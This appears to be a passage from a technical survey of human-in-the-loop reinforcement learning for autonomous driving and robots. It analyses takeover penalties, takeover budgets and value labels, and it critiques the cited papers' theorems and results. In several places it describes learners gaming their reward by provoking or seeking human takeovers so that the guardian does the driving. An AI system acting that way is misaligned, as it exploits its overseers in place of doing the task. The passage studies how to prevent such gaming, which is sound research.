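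Better tuning of the usual update might have narrowed that gap. Stooke and colleagues found that the oscillations depend heavily on how fast the price adjusts. In their experiments, faster updates removed the oscillations but reduced the reward. The proportional term gave good results over a wide range of update speeds.

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared a fixed price, the usual update and a controller on eight simulated robot tasks, with ten runs per setting. No method was consistently best, and changing the limit within a task could change which method did best. In one navigation task, all three exceeded the limit of 25 on average. The tasks limited hazards and speed instead of takeovers, and the controller used only one set of gains, without the term for change. The results are still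 a reason not to generalize from one budget in one driving task.

Removing the task reward hurt performance less than removing the controller, with success at 79% and a safety cost of 0.43. This ablation kept the conservative term, which favors the guardian's actions just as the takeover penalty does. The result therefore shows how much a learner can gain from takeovers as a whole, but not from the penalty alone.

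Later work in robotics applies a self-adjusting penalty to a different quantity, the robot's deviation from human corrections. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) sets a separate penalty multiplier for each state and allows more deviation where the corrections vary. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also varies the allowed deviation between parts of a movement. Its robots averaged 91% success on four tasks, against 58% for a method that trained on human corrections without this constraint. They also needed less human intervention on the three real-world tasks, but the methods differed in other ways, so the multiplier may not account for all of the improvement.

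### When the learner cannot meet the budget

Peng and colleagues also varied the confidence level $\eta$. At zero, the method reduces to soft actor-critic. Above 0.05, performance fell as $\eta$ rose, because the learner had less freedom to try its own actions. At 1, where the guardian does all the driving, $\lambda$ became very large and training worsened.

If the guardian drives every step of a 500-step episode, the excess is 480 and the proportional term alone sets the price at 2,400. The accumulated term adds 4.8 at every update. The learner cannot lower the count because the switch rejects all its proposals, so the price keeps rising.

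The penalty also doesn't help the policy choose between actions in this situation. Every action leads to the same number of takeovers, so an accurate takeover critic would rate all actions equally. In practice, the critic network makes small errors that vary between actions. Multiplied by a price in the thousands, those errors can outweigh real differences in reward, and the policy then chooses actions based on noise.

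*Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) describes a related failure in vehicle control. When the vehicle broke a safety limit, the multiplier grew quickly and magnified the policy's updates, and training oscillated. The experiments used a single random seed. Stooke and colleagues keep the size of the updates steady by dividing the whole loss by $1+\lambda$, which expert-guided policy optimization does not do. This division wouldn't help a learner whose takeover budget is impossible to meet, because at a multiplier of 2,400 the reward would still have only 1/2,400 of the weight of the takeover penalty.

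A milder version of the problem can arise at lower values of $\eta$. If the guardian is so strict that even a competent learner would exceed 20 takeover steps, the price stays high and pushes the learner to imitate the guardian, even if that reduces its reward.

### A run with a human guardian

In a small additional experiment, Peng and colleagues replaced the trained guardian with a person, who decided when to take over without the likelihood switch. The learner practiced on a single map for 15,000 steps, and the person drove for only a small part of them.

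The learner then completed 90% of its test drives, compared with 95% for the person. Soft actor-critic with a crash limit completed 94%, but it needed 185,000 steps and accumulated a safety cost of about 453 during training, compared with about 6 for the supervised learner. A policy that copied 15,000 steps of the person's own driving never reached the destination.

The reported spread of 0.30 in the learner's success rate matches what individual drives would produce if 90% of them succeeded, so it appears to describe variation between test drives rather than between training runs. The experiment used only one person and one map, so it can't show how much the result depends on the supervisor or the location.

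### What the training-risk theorem covers

Let $\hat V$ be the expected discounted number of unsafe steps that the mixed policy takes during training, and let $\epsilon$ be the guardian's highest chance of an unsafe action in any state. The upper limit that Peng and colleagues proved is then

$$\hat V\ \le\ \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\epsilon}{\eta\,(1-\gamma)}+\frac{\epsilon\,\gamma\,K_\eta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

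where $K_\eta$ is the largest area of steering and throttle settings that the switch accepts in any state. The first term covers the guardian's own mistakes. The term with $\eta$ in the denominator covers unsafe proposals that the switch lets through. The guardian rarely acts unsafely, so few unsafe actions can have a likelihood above $\eta$. The last term covers accepted actions that lead to states where the guardian itself may later fail.

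Suppose the guardian errs at most once in 1,000 steps, $\eta$ is 0.05, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $K_\eta$ is 1. The limit is then

$$\hat V\ \le\ 0.1+2+9.9=12$$

The same reasoning gives a limit of 0.1 for the guardian driving alone, so the pair's limit is 120 times as high. The discounted total can't exceed 100, even if every step is unsafe. If the guardian errs once in 120 steps, the pair's limit reaches 100 and the theorem provides no guarantee. Training was almost crash-free, which is much better than the theorem guarantees.

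The proof also assumes that the learner's likelihood for any action is at most 1, which is true when a policy chooses from a finite list of actions. Steering and throttle are continuous, so their likelihood is a density, which can exceed 1 when the policy concentrates on a narrow range. A learner could break the limit by concentrating on a small set of unsafe actions that the switch accepts. The theorem therefore needs an extra condition on the learner's policy when actions are continuous.

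Above all, the theorem concerns driving with the guardian present, and it includes neither the budget $C$ nor the price $\lambda$. A learner that always headed off the road and triggered a takeover would satisfy the theorem, because the guardian would do all the driving. The learner trained without a penalty behaved much like this.

Xue and colleagues prove a result that does include the learner alone. If $J$ is the expected discounted reward and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward for one step, then

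$$|J(\pi_{\text{mix}})-J(\pi_L)|\ \le\ \frac{\beta R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\pi_G-\pi_L\rVert_1$$

The left side is reliance, measured in reward. On the right, $\beta$ is the takeover rate, weighted toward states where the two policies differ most. The last factor is the policies' average disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 2. Fewer takeovers therefore lower the limit on reliance, which supports the idea behind a takeover budget.

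But at a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000. If rewards range from 0 to $R_{\max}$, the two drivers' totals can't differ by more than $100R_{\max}$ anyway, so the limit is informative only when $\beta$ times the disagreement is below 0.01. If the learner disagrees completely with its guardian, the weighted takeover rate must be under half a percent for the limit to be informative.

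## Charging human takeovers by how far the two actions differ

Expert-guided policy optimization needs a task reward and a guardian whose action likelihoods are available to the switch. A human guardian cannot supply these likelihoods, and Li and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a reward that covers overtaking, yielding, emergency stops and negotiating with other drivers. Their method, human-AI copilot optimization, uses no task reward, likelihood test or budget. The learner learns from a person's corrections, and it receives a penalty for each takeover that depends on how far the direction of its action differed from that of the person's.

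### From corrections to a policy

The proxy value $Q(s,a)$ comes from a network that training adjusts to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[(y-Q(s,\hat a))^2+I\,\bigl(Q(s,a_L)-Q(s,a_G)\bigr)\Bigr],\qquad y=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_L}\bigl[Q(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi_L(a'\mid s')\bigr]$$

As in expert-guided policy optimization, the term with $I$ favors the human's action over the learner's proposal on takeover steps. The squared term is temporal-difference learning without the reward. Apart from adding the $\alpha$ bonus for varied actions, it only carries value from the corrections back to earlier actions.

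For the human's action on a takeover step, the formula's two terms balance when $Q$ is half a point above the target $y$, so a correction works like a reward of 0.5 for each step the human drives. If the learner comes to act like the human throughout a 30-step correction, these rewards add up to about 13 after discounting. The rejected proposal has no such balance point because the car never executes it, so temporal-difference learning never pulls its value back up. Its value stops falling only because the network tends to give similar actions similar values.

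A separate takeover critic predicts the charges $C$ that lie ahead, and the policy maximizes the proxy value minus that prediction:

$$Q^C(s,a)=C(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q^C(s',a')\bigr],\qquad \max_{\pi_L}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[Q(s,a_L)-\alpha\log\pi_L(a_L\mid s)-Q^C(s,a_L)\bigr]$$

The takeover value has a fixed weight of one, whereas expert-guided policy optimization adjusts the weight on its takeover penalty during training. A weight of one is convenient, but nothing ensures that the takeover and proxy values are on the same scale. A single penalty can't exceed 2, and proxy values can grow well beyond that. Li and colleagues tested the method with and without the takeover value and report no other weights.

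### The cosine charge

Each action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for throttle, and can be drawn as an arrow. The charge compares the directions of the two arrows:

$$C=1-\frac{a_L\cdot a_G}{\lVert a_L\rVert\,\lVert a_G\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The charge is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. In these invented examples, negative steering means left and negative throttle means braking.

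| Learner's action | Human's action | Cosine | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −0.1), brakes gently | (0, −1), brakes fully | 1 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.4), accelerates to the right | (−0.3, 0.4), accelerates to the left | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| (0, 0.5), accelerates | (0, −0.5), brakes | −1 | 2 |

The gentle braking in the top row could end in a crash, but it carries no penalty because the cosine ignores how forceful an action is. The proxy value partly compensates, because training still lowers the value of the gentle braking relative to the human's full braking. The opposite problem arises when both actions are close to zero. If the learner touches the throttle at 0.01 and the human touches the brake at 0.01, the car behaves almost identically either way, but the penalty is 2. When either driver steers straight and leaves both pedals alone, the formula divides by zero, so the penalty is undefined.

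The learner is penalized only on the first step of a takeover. Li and colleagues reason that the learner's action at that step made the human step in, so it went against the human's intention. A 200-step takeover therefore adds no more penalty than a two-step one, and several short corrections can add much more than one long one. Five takeovers at 0.72 each total 3.6 before discounting, while a human who keeps control for the whole stretch triggers a single penalty of 0.72. The penalty therefore directly discourages frequent takeovers, but it lowers the takeover rate only if fewer takeovers also mean less human driving. Expert-guided policy optimization instead directly limits how long the guardian drives, because its budget counts every step the guardian is in control.

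### Late reactions and the constant charge

The simplest charge would be 1 for every takeover. Li and colleagues avoided it because people react late. Training ran at about ten steps a second, so a half-second reaction time delays a takeover by about five steps. By then the learner may have begun to correct itself. If it drifts toward the road's edge and the human grabs the wheel just as it steers back, a constant charge penalizes the correction, while the cosine charge is close to zero because both are steering the same way.

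This avoids penalizing the correction, but it also leaves the original mistake unpenalized. The drift toward the edge happened before the takeover, so it can be penalized only through the value passed back from the first takeover step. If the penalty at that step is zero, no penalty reaches the drift.

When Li and colleagues replaced the cosine charge with a constant 1, the learner completed none of its test drives. They report that it never left its starting point and attribute this to badly timed charges. The scores don't quite fit that description, because the learner averaged a return of 23 and a safety cost of 0.42 per drive, and a car that never moved would get no reward for progress or speed. It may have crept forward in some drives.

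The experiment was a single run with one human, and it changed the size of the penalty as well as its timing. The constant penalty is always 1, while the cosine penalty shrinks as the learner's action approaches the human's. The constant version may therefore have failed because its total penalty was too large, with no task reward to offset it. Scaling the constant penalty down to the cosine penalty's average would have tested whether size, rather than timing, caused the failure.

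Newer methods move the charge back in time. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, trained a robot arm on tasks such as routing a cable around a post and plugging it in. They subtract a penalty from the reward of each of the last few steps before a human takes over:

$$\tilde r_{t-i}=r_{t-i}-\lambda_{\text{int}}\,\rho^{\,i},\qquad i=0,\dots,n-1$$

With a penalty $\lambda_{\text{int}}$ of 1 and a decay $\rho$ of 0.5, the last step before the takeover loses 1 point, the one before it 0.5 and the one before that 0.25. Only the first few takeovers in an attempt are penalized, so that many rescues don't outweigh the reward for success. In an ablation, the penalty made training substantially more efficient, but learning directly from the human's corrections mattered more for final performance.

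A fixed decay still penalizes harmless steps before a takeover. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* instead learns a penalty for each action by comparing stretches of driving that ended in a takeover with stretches that didn't. The human also reports how much error they were tolerating at the time. A stretch that ended in a takeover is ranked below one without a takeover only if the human was at least as tolerant during the stretch that ended in a takeover.

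### Original results

Li and colleagues trained on 50 MetaDrive scenes and tested the learner alone on 50 others. The main experiment had three runs, each with one human.

| Method | Training steps | Crashes in training | Success rate | Safety cost per drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | – | – | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Copilot optimization | 30,000 | 30 | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.31 |
| Soft actor-critic, crash penalty | 1,000,000 | about 2,800 | 0.82 ± 0.18 | 0.73 ± 1.18 |
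| Conservative Q-learning on recorded driving | 36,000 recorded | – | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 6.82 ± 5.10 |
| Copying recorded driving | 36,000 recorded | – | 0.01 ± 0.03 | 1.00 ± 0.45 |

The copilot learner matched ordinary reinforcement learning with about a thirtieth of the practice and a hundredth of the crashes. The methods that learned from recordings did far worse than the copilot learner, even though they had over four times as much human driving as the roughly 8,300 steps it received. Evidently, it helped that the corrections began in situations the learner had got itself into. Some later reruns of copilot optimization had much lower success rates, although the one in *HAIM-DRL* matched the original 83%.

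The takeover rate fell steadily during training, and so did the total charge per drive. The decline can't all be attributed to the charge, because a learner that improves for any reason needs fewer corrections. Li and colleagues don't show how the takeover rate changed in the run without a charge.

In CARLA, with a labeled top-down view as input, the method trained for about ten minutes in one town and then completed 35% of drives in another. It reached that rate in 8,000 steps, while ordinary reinforcement learning needed 500,000 and had about seven times the safety cost. Neither figure comes with a spread between runs.

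The learner also picked up the human's caution. Human guardians usually rescue a car by slowing it down, so many of their corrections include braking. Li and colleagues note that their learner drove slowly and often gave way at intersections where it didn't need to.

The learner completed 40% of its test drives when the human took over rarely and then drove for a long time, compared with 83% when takeovers were frequent and short. Li and colleagues point out that rare takeovers produce few penalties. Rare takeovers also give the learner fewer examples of how a recovery begins, and a human who steps in rarely probably steps in later. The 40% comes from a single run, and the paper doesn't report how many steps the human drove in it, so the total amount of guidance may have differed too.

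The paper includes a limit on unsafe steps during training, similar to the one for expert-guided policy optimization. The symbols $\epsilon$ and $K$ mean the same as $\epsilon$ and $K_\eta$ did there, with the human as guardian, and $\kappa$ limits the unsafe proposals that the human lets through. The printed theorem is

$$\hat V\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Bigl[\epsilon+\kappa+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon^2}{1-\gamma}K\Bigr]$$

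The $\epsilon^2$ appears only in the last line of the proof, where it replaces the $\epsilon$ of the line before without justification. With $\epsilon$ and $\kappa$ at 0.001, $K$ at 1 and $\gamma$ at 0.99, the printed bound is 0.21, but the proof supports only a bound of 10.1. The guarantee is therefore about as loose as the earlier one, and it doesn't involve the takeover penalty.

### A second charge for disturbing traffic

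*HAIM-DRL* keeps the proxy value, the cosine charge and first-step charging, and adds a charge for disrupting the cars behind. At each step the program predicts how the following cars will react if the learner holds its current action for a short time. For this it uses the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how drivers adjust their speed to the car ahead. If $v_t$ is the followers' average speed now and $v_{t+T}$ their predicted average speed, the charge is

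$$C^{D}=1-\exp\bigl(-(v_{t+T}-v_t)\bigr)$$

The learner pays it only when its acceleration first crosses a threshold, so that small adjustments cost nothing. A third critic, $Q^D$, predicts future disturbance charges, and the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\psi\,Q-\alpha\log\pi_L-\beta\,Q^C-\varphi\,Q^D\bigr]$$

The weight $\beta$ replaces the fixed weight of one on the takeover value, and a higher $\beta$ should make the learner less dependent on the human. The paper's ablations don't vary $\beta$.

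As printed, the disturbance charge has the wrong sign for braking. If the followers slow down by 1 meter per second, the charge is $1-e$, or about −1.7, which rewards the learner for holding up traffic. If they speed up by the same amount, the charge is 0.63, which penalizes the learner. Taking the absolute value of the speed change would give the behavior the paper describes. The paper's software may do this, since the trained car braked more gently than one trained by copilot optimization.

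The disturbance rate fell from 0.038 under copilot optimization to 0.023 or 0.0023, depending on which of the paper's tables is correct. The text gives a value of around 0.02, which favors the higher figure. The success rate hardly changed, rising from 83% to 85% with three runs of each method. The human drove for about 7,800 steps instead of 8,400, a difference not much larger than the spread of about 460 between runs. Without the disturbance penalty, the success rate was still 85%, so the penalty seems to have made the car drive more smoothly without making it more likely to reach its destination.

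*HAIM-DRL* also repeats the earlier ablations, again with one run each. A constant charge gave a success rate of 2%, and rare, long takeovers gave 39.7%, the same figure that Li and colleagues reported. The returns and safety costs are also within a few points of the originals. Results from a different human driver would normally vary more than this, so the repeated ablations add little independent support.

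*Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), which combines human feedback with knowledge of physics, reports milder effects. Its learner completed 46% of drives without the cosine penalty and 58% when the human took over less often. Without the cosine penalty it averaged 14 km/h, so it was still driving. The total failure under a constant penalty may therefore be specific to copilot optimization, in which the learner's only incentive to drive is the value that spreads from human corrections.

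### Subtracting a fixed penalty from the task reward

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop AI*, keep the task reward and subtract 10 points from it on the first step of each takeover:

$$\tilde r_t=r_t-10\cdot\mathbf{1}\bigl[I_t=1\ \text{and}\ I_{t-1}=0\bigr]$$

The last factor is 1 when a takeover begins and 0 otherwise. A takeover usually lasts for several steps, but the human has judged the situation harmful only at the first, so they penalize only that step. Li and colleagues give a similar reason. The method has no separate takeover critic, so the ordinary action value includes the penalty.

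This penalty is constant and as vulnerable to late reactions as the one that left the copilot learner at its starting point. But in this experiment the learner controlled only the steering wheel, so it couldn't avoid takeovers by staying still.

A penalty per takeover also depends on where one takeover ends and the next begins. In the simulator, the human took control by turning the wheel more than five degrees, and the learner regained control once the wheel had been still for 0.2 seconds. A person who held the wheel steady through a bend would have handed the car back without meaning to, and the learner would have lost another 10 points at the person's next correction.

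*Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, by Wu, Huang and colleagues, describes a related method that penalizes a takeover by 10 points, the same as a collision. The program stores the penalty with the executed action, which on a takeover step is the human's, so it lowers the value of the correction instead of the rejected proposal. This doesn't turn the policy against the correction, because on those steps the policy learns only by imitating the human. Once the policy imitates the human there, the lower value passes back to earlier steps and discourages the actions that led to the takeover.

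The paper offers a proof that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged. It relies on a known result that you can add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to a reward without changing the best policy, where $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state. The proof gives $\Phi$ a negative value in unacceptable states and 0 elsewhere, which produces the penalty when the car enters an unacceptable state. But the formula also requires a bonus of slightly more than 10 points when the car returns to an acceptable state, to make up for the penalty. The proof leaves out this step, and the actual method never gives the bonus. The formula also gives no penalty if the human's correction keeps the car out of the unacceptable state.

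The paper concedes that its assumption of consistent human judgement rarely holds, because attention varies and people disagree. But the argument fails even for a consistent human, and a penalty for which the argument did hold would do little to prevent provoked takeovers. In the earlier example, the learner earned 6 points by steering back from the road's edge and 8 by making the guardian take over. A penalty of 10 reduces the 8 to −2, and it works because it changes which policy is best while the guardian is present.

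In an ablation in the same paper, the penalty helped in both test tasks, a left turn across traffic and a congested highway. The researchers gave more credit to replaying the most useful human corrections more often. To make the tests repeatable, they had a program trained to imitate a person supply the takeovers, so the results don't include the lapses and delays of a live human.

The 2023 study, by contrast, recruited 40 people. Ten of them guided the learner in two ways, watching either every drive or only 30 of every 100. The human drove 25% of steps in the first case and 15% in the second. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference in the learner's training rewards. This is compatible with the large gap between frequent and rare takeovers in the copilot study, because here the human was absent for most drives but could still intervene briefly and often in the others. With ten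 participants, a moderate difference could also have gone undetected. On the drives without human help, learners with continuous guidance scored somewhat better, with a $p$-value of 0.064.

The trained learners then drove alone in five unfamiliar scenarios. Those trained with the study's own method, which gives more weight to human actions that look better than the learner's, completed every test. Learners trained with two older human-guided methods that penalize takeovers completed 77% and 65%, while a learner trained without a human completed 85%. Penalizing takeovers therefore did not ensure that human guidance improved how the learner drove alone. Wu and colleagues suggest that poor human actions had disrupted the training of the two older methods.

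## Low value labels for overridden actions

In human-AI copilot optimization, the value of a rejected action has no fixed lower limit, and a second network predicts the takeover penalties. Proxy value propagation, which Peng, Mo and colleagues first presented in 2023, needs neither a task reward nor a second network for takeovers. In each state where the human takes over, it trains the value network to output +1 for the human's action and −1 for the learner's rejected proposal.

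### From labels to a policy

The program keeps two replay buffers, one for steps the learner drives and one for steps the human drives. The human's buffer also records what the learner proposed at each step. The value network then minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\bigl[(Q(s,a_G)-1)^2+(Q(s,a_L)+1)^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}\bigl[(Q(s,\hat a)-\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'))^2\bigr]$$

The first part fits the two labels. The second part applies temporal-difference learning, without a reward, to the steps of both drivers, which carries the labels back to earlier states. The policy learns to choose the action with the highest value.

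Steering and throttle vary continuously, so the program can't compare every possible next action to find the one with the highest value. Instead, it uses the action the learner's policy would choose, which should come close to the best one as training proceeds.

Suppose the learner approaches a broken-down car through three states: far, near and close. It drives itself in the far and near states. In the close state it proposes to hold its course, but the human steers around the car. The values below use a discount factor of 0.9.

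| State | Action | Value while the learner would still hold its course | Value once it would steer around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | Hold course (rejected) | −1 | −1 |
| Close | Steer around (human) | +1 | +1 |
| Near | Carry on | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Far | Carry on | −0.81 | 0.81 |

The −1 label lowers the value of earlier steps only while the learner would still repeat its mistake. Early in training, carrying on therefore looks worse than changing lanes onto an open road, which has a value of about 0. Later, when the learner would no longer repeat the mistake, carrying on has a value of 0.9, and the learner can be drawn toward the takeover state, as in copilot optimization. This does little harm if the learner can by then steer around the car by itself.

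*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate critic that learns only from the task reward, so that a bonus for human corrections does not pass back to the robot's earlier mistakes. Proxy value propagation has no task reward, so it can pass back only the labels.

The table treats the labels as exact, but temporal-difference learning also pulls the value of the human's action toward $y$, the discounted value of what comes next. If the two terms have equal weight, the value settles at $(1+y)/2$. If nothing of value follows the correction, steering around is worth 0.5, and carrying on is worth 0.45 in the near state and about 0.41 in the far one.

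In a long takeover, each human action leads to another one with a high value, but the total value can't exceed 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, it levels off at about 0.99 however long the human drives. The incentive to seek long takeovers is therefore much weaker than in copilot optimization, where a 30-step correction could have a value of about 13.

### Why the label is a value and not a reward

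A reward of −1 can't simply be attached to a rejected action, because the buffer contains only the state that followed the human's action. Using that state would give the learner credit for the rescue. If the road beyond the broken-down car has a value of 0.9, a reward of −1 for holding course would produce a target of $-1+0.9\times0.9=-0.19$, and the mistake would look almost harmless. Rewarding only the human's steps avoids this false credit, but that version taught the learner to misbehave constantly.

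A label sets the rejected action's entire value, so it doesn't require a next state. The effect is the same as if the action had ended the drive with a penalty of 1. RLIF avoids the problem of the missing next state by penalizing the last step the learner actually drove, whose next state is known.

### A penalty with a lower limit

The −1 is a takeover penalty because it depends only on the human's decision to take over. The program applies it whether or not the rejected action would have caused a crash.

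The program applies the label at every step of a takeover. While the human drives, the learner keeps proposing actions, and each proposal gets a −1 even after the danger has passed. If a proposal matches the human's action, that action receives both labels, and the best compromise between them is 0. The penalty therefore weakens as the learner and the human agree more, but a human who keeps control for too long also reduces the credit for good driving.

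The labels also limit how far values can move. The update to a rejected action's value is proportional to $Q+1$, so it stops when the value reaches −1. Discounting shrinks values as they propagate to earlier states, and no reward is added to them. If the network fits its data well, every value it learns from that data lies between −1 and 1.

Changing the labels to $+B$ and $-B$ doesn't change which action is best. If $L_B$ is the loss with labels of size $B$, then

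$$L_B(BQ)=B^2L_1(Q)$$

The network that minimizes the loss therefore gives the same values multiplied by $B$. With labels of ±10, carrying on in the near state is worth 9 instead of 0.9, but the actions keep the same order. In practice, larger labels also mean larger training updates, so the learner may not reach that solution equally well at every label size. Peng, Mo and colleagues used labels of size 1 in all four test environments.

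The size of the labels matters if training includes anything on a different scale, such as a task reward or a bonus for varied actions. It also matters if only one label changes. With labels of +1 and −5, the human's action would still rank higher, but a proposal that matched it would settle at −2 instead of 0. The program would then penalize the learner for takeovers in which it had proposed the right action.

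### The same loss beside conservative Q-learning

Multiplying out the two label terms shows how the method relates to conservative Q-learning:

$$(Q_G-1)^2+(Q_L+1)^2=2(Q_L-Q_G)+Q_L^2+Q_G^2+2$$

Here $Q_G$ and $Q_L$ are the values of the human's action and the rejected proposal. The constant 2 has no effect on training.

| Part of the loss | Conservative Q-learning | Proxy value propagation |
|---|---|---|
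| Lowers values | Actions the current policy would choose, in all recorded states | Rejected proposals, on takeover steps |
| Raises values | Actions in the data, in all recorded states | The human's actions, on takeover steps |
| Limits values | No separate term | $Q_L^2+Q_G^2$ |
| Temporal-difference learning | With a task reward | Without a reward |

Kumar and colleagues designed conservative Q-learning for fixed sets of recordings, where the reward ties the values to real outcomes. Their proof that it avoids overestimation also assumes that the data contain the actions whose values it lowers. This assumption fails for a rejected action, because the car never executes it in the state where the human blocked it. The squared terms limit the values, which the reward and the data would otherwise have to do.

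### Equal samples from both drivers

As the learner improves, the human drives less, and corrections become a smaller share of the stored steps. Peng, Mo and colleagues found that the learner could then forget the corrections. It sometimes failed to pull away at the start of a drive, even after the human had shown it how several times, because pulling away takes only a few steps and the buffer contained few examples of it.

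They therefore draw half of every batch from each buffer, as intervention-weighted regression does. In MetaDrive, each batch has 50 human steps and 50 learner steps. The human drove about 14,600 steps in the main experiment and the learner about 25,400, so by the end the program sampled each human step about 1.7 times as often as each learner step.

Equal sampling also keeps the penalty active when takeovers become rare, because half of every batch still contains old rejected proposals. This should help prevent the kind of forgetting Saunders and colleagues described.

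### Results in MetaDrive

Peng, Mo and colleagues trained the learner on 50 scenes and tested it without the human on 50 others. The human used a keyboard. For comparison, they trained the same underlying algorithm, TD3, with a task reward and no human.

| Method | Human steps | All steps | Crashes in training | Safety cost per test drive | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 30,000 | 30,000 | 39 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
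| Proxy value propagation | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 0.90 | 0.857 |
| Without propagation | 13,500 | 40,500 | 70 | 1.28 | 0.220 |
| With a task reward | 12,800 | 40,000 | 30 | 0.77 | 0.755 |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 35,800 | 45,000 | 52 | 1.46 | 0.465 |
| Copilot optimization | 19,200 | 40,000 | 130 | 1.65 | 0.139 |
| TD3 with a task reward | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The human drove 37% of the steps in training, and the learner then completed 85.7% of its test drives. TD3 completed fewer after 25 times as much practice. Training with the human was safer than training TD3, but the resulting learner crashed about twice as often in tests.

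These scores are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tested the learner at several points in training and reported the best result. They reported a spread between runs only for the full method (4 percentage points) and TD3. The two ablations and the other methods with a human guardian apparently had one run each.

Propagation made the largest difference. Without it, the network had labels only for states where the human had taken over, and success fell to 22%. The learner still earned about 70% of the full method's return, so it could drive part of the way.

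Adding the task reward lowered success by 10 points, although it also reduced crashes and the number of steps the human drove. Peng, Mo and colleagues suggest that the reward may conflict with what the human wants. The labels may also be too small. At 30 km/h and ten steps a second, MetaDrive's reward for distance alone can add up to about 80 after discounting. A label of +1 is high when there is no reward, but next to values of that size it marks the human's correction as a poor action.

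### Removing the limit and adding randomness

The other ablations took place in CARLA, where the learner trained and was tested in the same town.

| Version | Human steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 6,600 | 0.73 |
| With a task reward | 4,400 | 0.47 |
| Without equal sampling | 2,800 | 0.33 |
| Without the learner's own steps | 4,200 | 0.33 |
| With the unbounded conservative loss | 8,000 | 0.27 |
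| With a random policy | 12,300 | 0.20 |

Every success rate is close to a multiple of one fifteenth, so each test probably consisted of about 15 drives. The ablations again had one run each. The large drops are probably real, but the ranking of the weaker versions is unreliable.

With the unbounded loss, values grew much larger, and the gap between the human's actions and the learner's became harder to see. Peng, Mo and colleagues explain that this loss keeps raising the value of extreme human actions, such as full steering, so the learner quickly adopts them. The squared terms stop that increase in value.

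The full method uses a deterministic policy, which always chooses the same action in the same state. With a random policy, the car swerved so often that the human found it hard to react when it suddenly headed off the road, and the human had to drive almost twice as many steps. But removing the randomness from copilot optimization lowered its success rate from 40% to 20%.

### Mobile robots

In 2025, *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* adapted the method to physical robots under the name PVP4Real. It keeps the two labels, propagation without a reward and equal sampling. It also trains the policy to imitate the human directly, by minimizing

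$$-\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q(s,\pi_L(s))\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[I\,\log\pi_L(a_G\mid s)\bigr]$$

The first term favors high-valued actions, and the second makes the human's action more likely on takeover steps. The size of the labels matters here because larger labels strengthen only the first term, so the learner relies more on values and less on imitation. The paper sets the size to 1.

A delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor from color and depth images, avoiding obstacles and people. Training took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and less than 15 minutes in total. The paper compared the robot's policy, in 20 trials of each task, with one that copied about 2,000 steps of human driving.

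| Task | PVP4Real | Copying human driving |
|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Avoiding a moving person | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Emergency stop | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The delivery robot and a four-legged robot also learned to follow a person. The four-legged robot succeeded in every trial, including those with sharp turns that nobody had demonstrated. The copying policy always failed on these turns.

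PVP4Real's only takeover penalty is the −1 value label on overridden actions. The robot trials don't show how much that label helped, because the imitation-only policy used for comparison lacked both value learning and corrections while it drove. In MetaDrive, with a trained policy as guardian and eight runs, PVP4Real needed fewer guardian steps than the original method. Both methods use the same labels, so the imitation added in PVP4Real is the likelier cause.

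### Labels for a range of outcomes

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, replace each single value with a bell curve. The network estimates an average $Q$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which describes how much the outcome might vary. For a label $y$ of +1 or −1, the loss is essentially

$$\frac{(y-Q)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\sigma$$

The label pulls harder when the network predicts little variation. Halving $\sigma$ makes the pull on the average four times as strong.

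The paper's formula for training on the −1 label has $1-Q$ where it should have $1+Q$. As written, it would push the value of a rejected action down faster and faster, with no lower limit. The definition of the loss is correct, and the trained car's performance suggests that the software uses that definition.

This version, distributional proxy value propagation, uses a random policy and adds a bonus for varied actions, so its values can go beyond the labels. It has no separate takeover penalty. With about 15,000 human steps out of 50,000, it completed 83% of its MetaDrive test drives, compared with 81% for the original method. Each result comes from three runs, and the difference is smaller than the spread between runs. The 81% was measured by a different research group and is close to the 85.7% in the original method's own paper, which helps confirm that result. The 83% also suggests that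 a random policy wasn't the only reason for the earlier failure in CARLA.

After the human leaves, the car practices for another 950,000 steps. A second policy starts as a copy of the human-guided one and learns from a task reward, while the human-guided policy stays fixed and acts as its guardian. The program lets the second policy drive only if it predicts, with at least 85% confidence, that this policy will earn more reward than the guardian.

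Suppose the second policy's expected return is 100 and the human-guided policy's is 90. If both estimates have a standard deviation of 10, the confidence is about 76%, and the human-guided policy drives. If both have a standard deviation of 5, the confidence rises to about 92%, and the second policy drives.

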